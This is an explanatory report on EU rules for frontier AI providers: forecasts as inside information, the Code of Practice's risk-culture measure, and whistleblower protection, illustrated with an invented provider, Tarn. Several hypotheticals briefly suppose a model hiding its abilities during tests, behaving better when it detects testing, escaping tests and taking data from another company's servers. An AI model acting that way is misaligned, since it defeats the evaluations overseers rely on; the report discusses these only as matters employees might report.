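A forecast can also be inside information, which people are not allowed to trade on. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, information counts if it is precise, is not public, concerns a company or its securities, and would probably have a significant effect on the securities' price. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a future event need only have a realistic prospect of happening and doesn't have to be more likely than not.

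If Tarn's shares traded on a European exchange, its 40% estimate might qualify as inside information, especially if passing the tier would force it to postpone a major product. An estimate of "one to four years" would probably be too vague. Tarn could still send its estimate to the AI Office, because the Regulation allows people to pass on inside information in the normal course of their duties. Officials who read it could not trade on it or tip off anyone else. Tarn might also have to publish it promptly, unless it met the conditions for a delay.

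In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic made a public statement about its future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, stated that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November a second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

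The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describes the model and its risks. Anthropic wrote there that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that this statement and the filing can both be true, because the system card assesses one model while the filing concerns Anthropic's expectations for its research. If Anthropic had sent both documents to the AI Office, the recital would have covered the expectations but not the assessment of Mythos 5.2.

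Anthropic also had reason to be careful with its wording. American law gives companies a safe harbour from some investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements, but not for statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Once Anthropic had published its expectation, it could no longer claim that expectation as a trade secret, although the data behind it might still qualify.

### Whether the AI Office should demand forecasts

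The best reason to demand forecasts is that safeguards take time to prepare. If the AI Office learns in March that a company may have a dangerous cyber model by December, it can arrange evaluators, question the company about its security and consider whether to warn hospitals or banks. If it first learns of the model at release, it has lost much of that time. Companies also know things about their unreleased models that outside forecasters can't see. If several companies separately expect to pass similar tiers at about the same time, their forecasts together give the AI Office better evidence than any one forecast could.

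A written forecast also makes it harder for a company to change its criteria later. If Tarn has already written down which test result would put a model in the next tier and when it expects that result, it will find it awkward to decide afterwards that the test wasn't important.

However, the forecasts may not be very accurate. Anthropic said that it might soon meet a threshold, and eight days later said that it had met it. The industry's objection to premature forecasts still has some merit, because a company's first Framework is due within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model. A nervous company could give a range too wide to be useful. The AI Office might also trust a precise-looking number too much and be unprepared if the model arrived early.

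Companies' incentives are a further problem. A high estimate prompts questions immediately, while a low one causes no trouble until it proves wrong, and even then the company can use the recital as an excuse. Companies therefore have good reason to err on the low side if the AI Office never follows up on missed dates, but to give very wide ranges if it treats every miss as a possible offence.

On balance, the forecasts seem worth having, because a well-run company needs them for its own planning and sharing them adds little burden. The reasons behind an estimate will often be more useful than the number. If Tarn explains that it assumed no improvement in training methods when it made its 40% estimate, the AI Office knows what to ask about next. When a forecast date proves wrong, the AI Office should ask for an explanation and fine only companies that concealed what they knew or were careless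 in answering a formal request.

A common format for forecasts would also help. The European Commission has described a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The Taskforce could ask every signatory to estimate the chance of passing each next tier within six, 12 and 24 months. The AI Office could then compare each company's estimates with those of other companies and with its own past estimates, which is hard if one company gives a probability and another gives a range of years.

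## What the risk-culture measure adds to whistleblower law

An employee who knows that a manager lowered a forecast before sending it to the AI Office needs a safe way to report this. The Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers in the EU to run an internal reporting channel. Measure 8.3 of the Chapter, on risk culture, goes further in some respects. It gives two practices as examples of what marks a healthy company: reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about a systemic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But workers can't go to court to enforce these examples.

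### What Measure 8.3 asks for

In the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. They must also take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Seven "examples of indicators" follow:

- leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the Framework to staff;
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
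- incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the Framework;
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy readily available to them;
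- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

Measure 8.3's list of seven indicators of a healthy risk culture is less strict than the lists in Measures 8.1 and 8.2. Measure 8.2 says the resources a company allocates to risk management "will include" staff, money, information and computing power, and the Chapter's glossary treats a list introduced this way as a minimum. Under Measure 8.1, a company that does everything on a checklist is presumed to comply. Measure 8.3 sets no minimum and creates no presumption, so a company doesn't automatically fail if it lacks one indicator, and meeting all seven doesn't prove that its culture is healthy.

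The indicators still matter as evidence. A company that dismissed a researcher for writing to the AI Office would struggle to argue that it promoted a healthy risk culture. Signatories must also keep track of their risk-management processes and key decisions and show them to the Office on request, so the Office could probably ask whether a company surveys its staff and what the results were.

The yearly notice is the easiest indicator to check, but it is undemanding. A company doesn't have to publish the policy on a website, since a copy on its intranet would do. The measure doesn't specify what the policy should contain, and it doesn't mention the AI Office's own Whistleblower Tool. A company could meet the indicator in full by sending an annual email that links to a vague policy.

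The non-retaliation indicator is more ambitious and covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. It applies to "any person" who learned the information through work for the signatory, which should include contractors. The person needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection.

The indicator's wording is unclear in two places. It refers to people "publishing or providing" information "to competent authorities". "Publishing" may mean going public, since nobody publishes information to an authority, but a company could argue that the indicator covers only reports to authorities. "Competent authorities" might not include the AI Office, which the Chapter usually mentions separately from national competent authorities. Excluding the Office would be odd because it supervises these models,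 and the Chapter's rule that commitments serve the assessment of systemic risk also supports including it.

A more serious weakness is that the non-retaliation indicator doesn't cover reports made inside the company. If an engineer warns a manager about a model and then loses a promotion, the engineer has to point to the more general indicators on open challenge and on acting on reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases.

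The two figures cover different groups, people who won awards and people who suffered retaliation. If they covered the same group, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. That pattern is still plausible, because a company can more easily punish someone whose complaint it has already heard.

### How non-retaliation lost its own commitment

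Non-retaliation used to have a stronger place in the Code. The drafts changed as follows:

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-retaliation | Part of a commitment on whistleblowing | A commitment of its own | An example of an indicator |
| Internal channels | Required of signatories with more than 50 employees | Not mentioned in the commitment | Their active use is an example of an indicator |
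| Telling workers how to report | Company procedures and any AI Office mailbox | Any AI Office mailbox, at least yearly | The company's own policy, yearly, as an example of an indicator |
| Healthy risk culture | Encouraged | Required | Required |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* based its whistleblowing commitment on Article 87 of the AI Act. It listed the Directive's main duties because many respondents had asked the drafters to repeat them. Its suggested performance measures included records of how many reports a company received and how quickly it acted. Another was a policy explaining how protection varied between countries, which would have been useful to staff in California. The security section called for "clear and public security whistleblower policies".

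The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the performance indicators. Its Commitment II.13 was a short promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, responded that the whistleblower protections had been "seemingly stripped back".

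That was only partly fair. Much of what the third draft removed summarized duties that companies already had under the Directive. The new commitment also covered information about systemic risks in general, while the old one covered only what the Directive did. The third draft was an improvement for a worker worried about a danger that might not be illegal.

The final Code of Practice weakened the provision on non-retaliation. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* listed 16 safety and security commitments, and the final Safety and Security Chapter has ten. Non-retaliation moved into the measure on risk culture, where it became an example. The drafters widened it from workers to "any person" and spelled out what counts as retaliation, but added a condition about reasonable grounds. They also removed the AI Office mailbox from the text,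 although the Office opened its Whistleblower Tool a few months later.

The second draft came with notes explaining each change, but the final Code has none, so it doesn't explain why non-retaliation no longer has its own commitment. One likely reason is that a company could argue a separate commitment imposed a duty the Act didn't contain. None of the four duties in Article 55 mentions whistleblowing, and Article 87, which does, works through the Directive and national law. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post about the third draft on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, made the general form of this argument. It warned of regulatory overreach and said the Code had to be fully aligned with the Act.

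The objection isn't conclusive. Article 56 of the Act says that codes should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which leaves room for more. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a company can't do this well if its staff are afraid to report those risks. The final text relies on this second argument, basing Commitment 8 on Article 55(1) and on recital 114, which mentions accountability and governance processes. Treating non-retaliation as part of risk culture made the protection easier to defend legally but much weaker.

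Companies may have had other reasons to resist. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic opposed the commitment in the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs called for better whistleblower protection in the same statement that referred to "challenging legal constraints", so they probably didn't think non-retaliation was unimportant when they demoted it.

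### What the Directive already requires inside a company

The Directive's rules on internal channels, in Articles 8 and 9, apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. A company with 50 or more workers must set up a secure channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. It may choose to accept reports in writing, orally or both, and must acknowledge each report within seven days. An impartial person or department must follow up the report diligently and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The company must also tell workers clearly how to report to the authorities.

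Feedback means telling the reporter what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company doesn't have to solve the problem within three months. If an engineer reports that a model may be hiding its abilities during tests, the company could truthfully reply after three months that it is still investigating.

The requirement that the person handling reports be impartial is also modest. That person can be an employee, and the Directive's recitals suggest that in smaller firms a compliance officer, legal officer or board member could do this alongside another job. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and penalties vary between states. Germany can fine a company up to €20,000 for failing to set up a reporting channel, which is very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

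Companies with 250 or more workers have had to run internal whistleblowing channels since December 2021, and those with 50 to 249 generally since December 2023. Since August 2026, companies that already took reports on subjects such as money laundering have also needed someone who can understand a report about a misleading model evaluation.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) examines whether the Directive protects people who delegate whistleblowing to AI agents or set up automated systems that pass information on. For example, an engineer might program a monitoring tool to send alarming test results straight to a regulator. The answer is unclear, and the engineer would be safer reading the results first and deciding personally whether to report them.

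### Corporate groups with a small EU subsidiary

The 50-worker threshold applies to each legal entity, not to the whole corporate group. This matters for American providers, which may have thousands of employees but only a small office in the EU.

Suppose Tarn, the invented provider, has 2,000 employees in California and 40 in a Dublin subsidiary. The subsidiary is below the threshold, so the Directive doesn't require it to have an internal channel, though a member state may require one from smaller companies after assessing the risks of their activities. The Dublin staff can still report to the authorities. The Directive doesn't oblige the Californian parent to set up a channel for its own staff either, because member states apply these rules to companies under their own jurisdiction.

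If the Dublin office grows to 60 people, it needs a reporting channel. The Commission took the view in 2021 that a subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers may use its parent's investigators, but must keep a local channel and let the reporter insist on a local investigation. A subsidiary with 250 or more must be able to investigate reports itself. Some member states instead let a parent company run the channel for the whole group. Even a good channel in Dublin may not help much, because the people who know most about Tarn's models work in California.

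Measure 8.3 is more useful here because it has no minimum number of workers and no geographical limit. It covers information from work "performed for the Signatory". If the Californian parent signed the Code, the yearly notice should also go to its Californian staff, and the non-retaliation indicator covers them. If only a European subsidiary signed, Tarn could argue that the measure applies only to that subsidiary. That would be an odd reading of a chapter about how a company develops its models, but a worker would be wise to check which company signed.

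Measure 8.3 also sets the same expectations for risk culture regardless of a signatory's size, whereas Measure 8.1 lets smaller companies use simpler oversight arrangements.

### Where the Code goes further than the Directive

| | Whistleblower Directive | Non-retaliation indicator in Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, through national law | An example in a voluntary code |
| Subject matter | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | Systemic risks from the signatory's models, whether or not there is a breach |
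| People covered | Workers and others with a work-related connection, including contractors and job applicants | Anyone who learned the information through work for the signatory |
| Recipients | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Competent authorities, and possibly the public |
| Remedy for the worker | Remedies under national law | None directly |

The most important difference is in subject matter. Suppose Tarn finds that its model behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested. Tarn reports this accurately in its Model Report, explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and releases the model. A researcher at Tarn thinks the explanation is badly wrong and tells the AI Office why.

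The researcher may be unable to identify a breach, because Article 55 leaves companies some room for judgement and Tarn hid nothing. The indicator still applies, because the information concerns a systemic risk and the researcher has good reason to believe it. This helps engineers, who usually know far more about a model's dangers than about the legal definition of a breach.

But if Tarn demotes the researcher, the Code offers no compensation and no way to get the old job back. The researcher isn't a party to the Code and can only complain to the AI Office. The Office could conclude that Tarn hadn't kept its commitment on risk culture and ask how else it was complying with Article 55. Even if this led to a fine, the researcher would receive none of the money.

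The researcher would need a claim under the laws that implement the Directive or under ordinary employment law. Tarn couldn't defend itself by showing that it had followed Measure 8.3, because the fourth recital leaves those laws untouched. In some countries, a promise in Tarn's own whistleblower policy might also be enforceable as part of the employment contract. AIWI's *AI Companies* therefore asks companies to state whether their policies create rights that individuals can enforce, and for whom.

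### Which companies publish their policies

The Initiative rates companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of retaliation complaints. The ratings cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

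In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* found that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the press revealed that it made departing staff sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic published its full policy in December 2025. By AIWI's count, four of the six companies still had published only fragments of their policies or nothing at all, and no company had reached Level 2.

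Anthropic's document covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. Anthropic had not published the policies that cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously to the executive in charge of the safety policy, or to the company's president if the report concerns that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI described as a first for a frontier AI company.

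Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's policy for offering few specific protections and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI has since updated the policy, according to The Information. The same article reported that an unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

Failing to publish a whistleblowing policy doesn't breach the Directive or the Code. Mistral has far more than 50 workers in France, so it must have a reporting channel, even if outsiders can't read the rules for using it. But publishing the policy would put little burden on a company. AIWI points out that such policies contain no trade secrets, and that 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study went further and published statistics on their cases.

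### How good the policies are, and whether staff trust them

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". On that criterion, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The paper reports that eight of the 12 scored 10% or lower, but since these five scored higher, at most seven could have.

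Anthropic scored well because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise non-retaliation. These scores measure only written promises in one type of document. A company could have a good policy elsewhere, or ignore the promises it had made.

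The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also looks at practice. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Three of the four indicators under "Governance and Accountability" concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate.

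Anthropic received a B in this area, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. Mistral and xAI both signed the Chapter, but neither answered the survey, so their grades may partly reflect what the reviewers couldn't see. Still, xAI scored 75% for its written promises and received an F a few months later, which suggests that a Framework is a poor guide to how a company is run.

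In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), all eight companies scored zero for letting people appeal the outcome of an investigation and zero for properly measuring how well their whistleblowing systems worked. Only two received any points for having independent, well-resourced investigators. The Directive doesn't require an appeal, so some of these zeros are compatible with EU law. The low scores for investigators are a bigger concern because the Directive requires impartial and diligent follow-up.

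A company can also have a decent policy and still treat critics with hostility. The 2026 Index called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but said that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), which quotes Measure 8.3 as a benchmark, describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. A British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order against disparaging Meta. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed the agreement voluntarily. Meta hasn't signed the Code, but the case shows why the non-retaliation indicator mentions legal action.

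The Institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which could mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to. More internal reports can be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. The study shows only a correlation, but it supports the Code's choice to treat active use of reporting channels, rather than a low number of complaints, as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

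The best public evidence of what staff think comes from AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey of current and former insiders. Many didn't know about their company's whistleblowing system or understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be used against them, and one former insider said managers were automatically told when someone took the whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't say how many people it asked, and people unhappy with their employer may have been more likely to reply. The companies could produce better evidence by running the anonymous surveys that Measure 8.3 describes, and the AI Office could ask each signatory for the results.

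## Who is protected when reporting to the AI Office

Because the Code of Practice gives workers no legal claim of their own, protection from retaliation depends mainly on the Whistleblower Directive. Someone who works in the EU and reports a suspected breach now has strong rights on paper, including the right to reveal trade secrets when the report requires it. EU law gives almost no protection to someone who works in California, and it may give none to someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. Both depend mainly on the AI Office keeping their names secret.

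### From Article 87 to national law

Article 87 of the AI Act, in the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them.

The EU usually extends whistleblower protection to a new law by amending *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers breaches of the laws listed in its annex. The Digital Markets Act, for example, amended the Directive in 2022 to add itself. The AI Act did not amend the Directive and relied on Article 87 instead.

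The Directive binds member states, so a worker who sues a private employer normally relies on the national law that implements it, and that law may simply copy the annex. Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might be late in updating their laws. If parliament hasn't added the AI Act, the employer can argue that national law doesn't cover the report. The worker can point out that national courts must read national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. The worker can also point out that Article 87 is part of a regulation, and regulations, unlike directives, can create rights between private parties without any national law. The Court of Justice has not decided whether one sentence in a regulation can make a whole directive create such rights.

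### Four tests

Reporters are protected only if they obtained their information through work. Current and former employees, job applicants, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors or suppliers all qualify. A customer who notices that a chatbot is dangerous is not covered. The ban on retaliation also protects the reporter's colleagues and relatives, and anyone who helps with the report. Koivula and Koch point out that a helper must be an individual, which excludes support organisations.

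The worker must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. A worker who makes an honest mistake is still protected. Protection also covers reports of reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to hide a breach. Under the Directive's recitals, the worker's motives are irrelevant, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

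The report must concern a breach, which means something that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. Suppose a company described one large training run as two so that neither crossed the 10^25 threshold. An employee could report this even if the company's lawyers had found a technically valid way to do it, because it would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

Finally, the report must go to a permitted recipient. A worker may use the company's internal channel or go straight to an authority. Article 6(4) of the Directive also protects people who report breaches to EU bodies, such as the AI Office, "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". Without it, the AI Office would be excluded, because the Directive defines "competent authority" as a national one. Workers who report anonymously are still protected if their employer later identifies them.

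Safety researchers could fail to meet this last condition without noticing, because they raise problems with their managers as part of the job. Ganz and Koch (2026) call this "duty speech" in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide mainly to American law. They want the law to protect it explicitly, because employers can argue that the employee was only doing their job. The Directive does not exclude duty speech from protection, but it expects an internal report to go through the company's reporting channel. A researcher who has only mentioned a failed test in the usual weekly summary may therefore not have made a report under the Directive.

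### Going public

Article 15 protects a worker who goes public in three situations. The first is when the worker has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The second is when the worker reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The third is when reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because evidence might be destroyed. National laws that protect people who speak directly to the press continue to apply. Koivula and Koch note that member states have implemented Article 15 differently, often treating public disclosure as a last resort.

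It is unclear whether a worker can use the first route if the AI Office does not respond. Article 15 refers to reports under the Directive's chapter on national authorities, and the Office is not a national authority. The sensible reading is that Article 6(4) treats reports to the Office in the same way, since otherwise workers who reported to it would be worse off than those who reported to a national authority. A worker can remove the doubt by also reporting to a national authority, which is much safer than relying on a court to accept this reading.

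### What a protected worker gains

The ban on retaliation covers threats and attempts as well as completed acts. The Directive's examples include dismissal, demotion, bad references, industry blacklists, psychiatric referrals and ending a contractor's contract early.

Much of an AI engineer's pay may be in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that Anthropic engineers have a median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. The Directive doesn't mention shares, but it forbids causing financial loss and requires full compensation, so a dismissed engineer should be able to claim for shares that had not yet vested. The value of those shares may be hard to prove if the company isn't listed.

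Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof. The worker need only show that they made a report and then suffered some harm at work. The court must then presume that the two are connected, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for its actions. This is more generous to workers than the standard Ganz and Koch recommend for American laws, under which the worker must first show that the report contributed to the retaliation. Anonymous reporters must prove that the report was theirs to use the presumption, so it helps to keep any receipt the authority sends.

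Under Article 21(2), a worker who breaks a duty of confidentiality isn't liable if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 21(7) expressly extends this to trade secrets and treats the disclosure as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. Koivula and Koch write that revealing a trade secret must also serve the public interest, but Article 21(7) doesn't set that condition. It therefore provides much of the clarity about trade secrets that the Chapter's chairs asked for, although the word "necessary" leaves it open to dispute how much a worker may send.

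Workers also aren't liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account. The Directive doesn't change the rules on classified information and legal privilege, so an engineer shouldn't attach a memo from the company's lawyers.

Under Article 24, nobody can sign these rights away. A non-disclosure agreement, a severance deal or a clause that sends every dispute to private arbitration can't stop a worker from making a protected report or suing over retaliation.

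### An engineer in Dublin

Suppose an engineer works for the Dublin subsidiary of Tarn, the invented provider, under an Irish contract. In October 2026 the engineer notices that Tarn's latest Model Report leaves out a cyberattack test that the model did alarmingly well on. Someone had messaged four people telling them to leave the test out. The engineer sends the test result and the message to the AI Office without telling Tarn.

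The engineer passes all four tests fairly comfortably. The information came from work, and the message gives the engineer good reason to believe that someone deliberately hid the result. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and document adversarial testing, so the omission looks like a breach. The Directive also covers breaches in another organisation that the worker deals with through work, so the engineer is protected even though the Californian parent wrote the report. The engineer keeps the protection even if Tarn later shows that the test was faulty and its result worthless.

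The amount of material also seems right, because the result and the message are what the AI Office needs to see the problem. If the engineer had also copied the model's weights, Tarn could argue that this wasn't necessary, and it would probably win.

In January Tarn passes the engineer over for promotion. Once the engineer proves that they made the report and lost the promotion, Tarn has to justify its choice. A shortlist it drew up in September, before the report, would be good evidence, and much more convincing than a poor performance review from November.

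Irish law removes some of the uncertainty about Article 87, because the Protected Disclosures Act already covers breaches of almost any legal obligation. Finding a national body to report to could be harder, because Ireland had not designated one for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide. Workers could, however, go to the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

### An employee who fears a lawful model

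Tarn also has a team in Munich, which has built a general-purpose model using a tenth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk. An employee finds that the model gives unusually good advice on growing dangerous viruses. The Commission hasn't designated the model, so Tarn treats Article 55 as irrelevant. The company has met its other duties and plans to release the model in a month. The employee reports the finding to the AI Office.

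An employee who accepts that Tarn is acting lawfully has no reasonable belief in a breach, which the Directive requires for protection. The information's usefulness to the Office, which could designate the model, doesn't change this.

The employee's best argument is that the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, while Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission of any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. If the employee's tests gave good reason to think this model's capabilities did, Tarn's failure to notify the Commission could be a breach. The report should say so, because the employee's job could depend on it. A biologist without a lawyer might not think to include this point.

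Ganz and Koch point out that nobody can report a violation where no law exists to violate. They prefer New York's approach, which protects reports of dangers to public health and safety. In the EU, this gap is smaller for frontier models because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk adequately, so a worker can report most serious concerns about such a model as suspected breaches of that duty. The gap remains for models below the frontier and for honest disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

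Some member states go further than the Directive requires. Irish law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, and French law covers threats to the public interest. German law stays closer to a list of violations, so it would probably not help the employee in Munich. Even in Ireland or France, the worker would need to check that the extra protection applies to a report to the AI Office. Article 6(4) covers reports to EU bodies only when they concern breaches within the Directive's scope, so a national authority may be the safer recipient.

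The AI Office still invites such reports. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, describes the Office's reporting tool as open to reports of harmful practices as well as suspected infringements. The employee in Munich could therefore make a report the Office invites and have no claim under the Directive if Tarn dismissed them for it. A warning about this on the form would help.

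### Conduct before release

The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026 raise the question of what an employee may report before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins.

Doubt about whether the Act applies is less of a problem for the worker than for the Commission, which must show that it applies before imposing a fine. The worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does, and an employer can hardly call that belief unreasonable when the AI Office has sent formal requests about the same kind of incident.

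The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen. If Tarn planned to release a model in six weeks without dealing with the model's tendency to escape from tests, an employee could report the breach before the release.

An employee would have the weakest case if Tarn never meant to sell the model and used it only for its own research, because Tarn could then argue that Article 55 doesn't apply. If the model had taken personal data from another company's servers, the employee would do better to report a breach of data protection law, which the Directive has covered from the start.

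### A contractor in San Francisco

Now suppose a contractor in San Francisco, working through a Californian staffing agency, tests how well Tarn's parent company protects its model weights. The contractor discovers that an access control described in the Model Report was never switched on. Tarn sells the model in the EU, so this looks like a breach of the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

The contractor can use the AI Office's tool but probably can't rely on the Directive. Under Koivula and Koch's condition, EU law must govern the professional relationship. This covers someone in the EU with a foreign contract and someone abroad with an EU employment contract, but not this contractor. The Directive doesn't state the condition explicitly, but it follows fairly naturally from how the Directive works. Member states apply the Directive through their own laws and courts, and a court in Dublin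 would seldom have jurisdiction over a Californian company that ended a Californian's contract. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, likewise states in *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* that workers in the United States may use the tool but that the AI Office can't protect them from retaliation.

American law offers little protection for reporting to the AI Office. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of certain safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, and even a qualifying employee is protected only when reporting to California's attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company, not to the AI Office. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal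 bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors too, and would cover reports of some serious dangers as well as violations of federal law.

Tarn might also sue the contractor for revealing trade secrets by sending details of its security. US federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, in order to report a suspected violation of law, but this does not cover disclosure to a Commission official in Brussels. The contractor should see a lawyer before sending anything, as AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) also advises. AIWI adds that American insiders may get protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate report.

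Many people in the contractor's position have even more to lose. Ganz and Koch point out that foreign staff in the United States may lose their visas along with their jobs, and then have to fight a case from abroad. If Tarn has signed the Code, ending the contract in retaliation would go against Measure 8.3, but the contractor couldn't enforce that, so in practice their protection is to stay anonymous.

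### Reports from before August 2026

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive covered the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning about that gap, which expressly included people who broke non-disclosure agreements to make a report. According to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission added that some AI-related reports might already qualify for protection because they concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

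AIWI went further and argued that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive already covered it. This isn't very convincing for general-purpose models, because the Directive covers product safety through the laws listed in its annex, and the AI Act isn't among them. Article 87 would also have added little if the Act had already been covered. The argument works better for AI inside a product such as a toy, because the annex includes toy safety law.

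A harder dispute would arise if someone reported a breach of Article 55 in June 2026 and the employer dismissed them in September. The employer would argue that, to be protected, the worker had to believe the report fell within the Directive's scope, and that the Commission had publicly said it didn't. The worker would reply that the dismissal came after the new rules took effect, and that new rules normally apply to new events. The Directive's wording slightly favours the employer. Anyone who reported early and still has the job can avoid the argument by sending the report again. The Directive doesn't require the information to be new, and the breach may date from any time since August 2025, when Article 55 began to apply.

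### The AI Office's tool

The European Commission describes a website where people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying details with anyone outside.

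According to eucrim, the Office also has two shorter deadlines before the three- or six-month deadline for feedback. It confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it can handle the matter. National authorities have seven days to confirm receipt, so the Office has given itself slightly longer.

Insiders can lose their anonymity by choosing the wrong form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the tool doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55. An engineer who used it to report a systemic risk would reveal their identity without having the complaint accepted. The third route, for companies that build on someone else's model, also requires a name.

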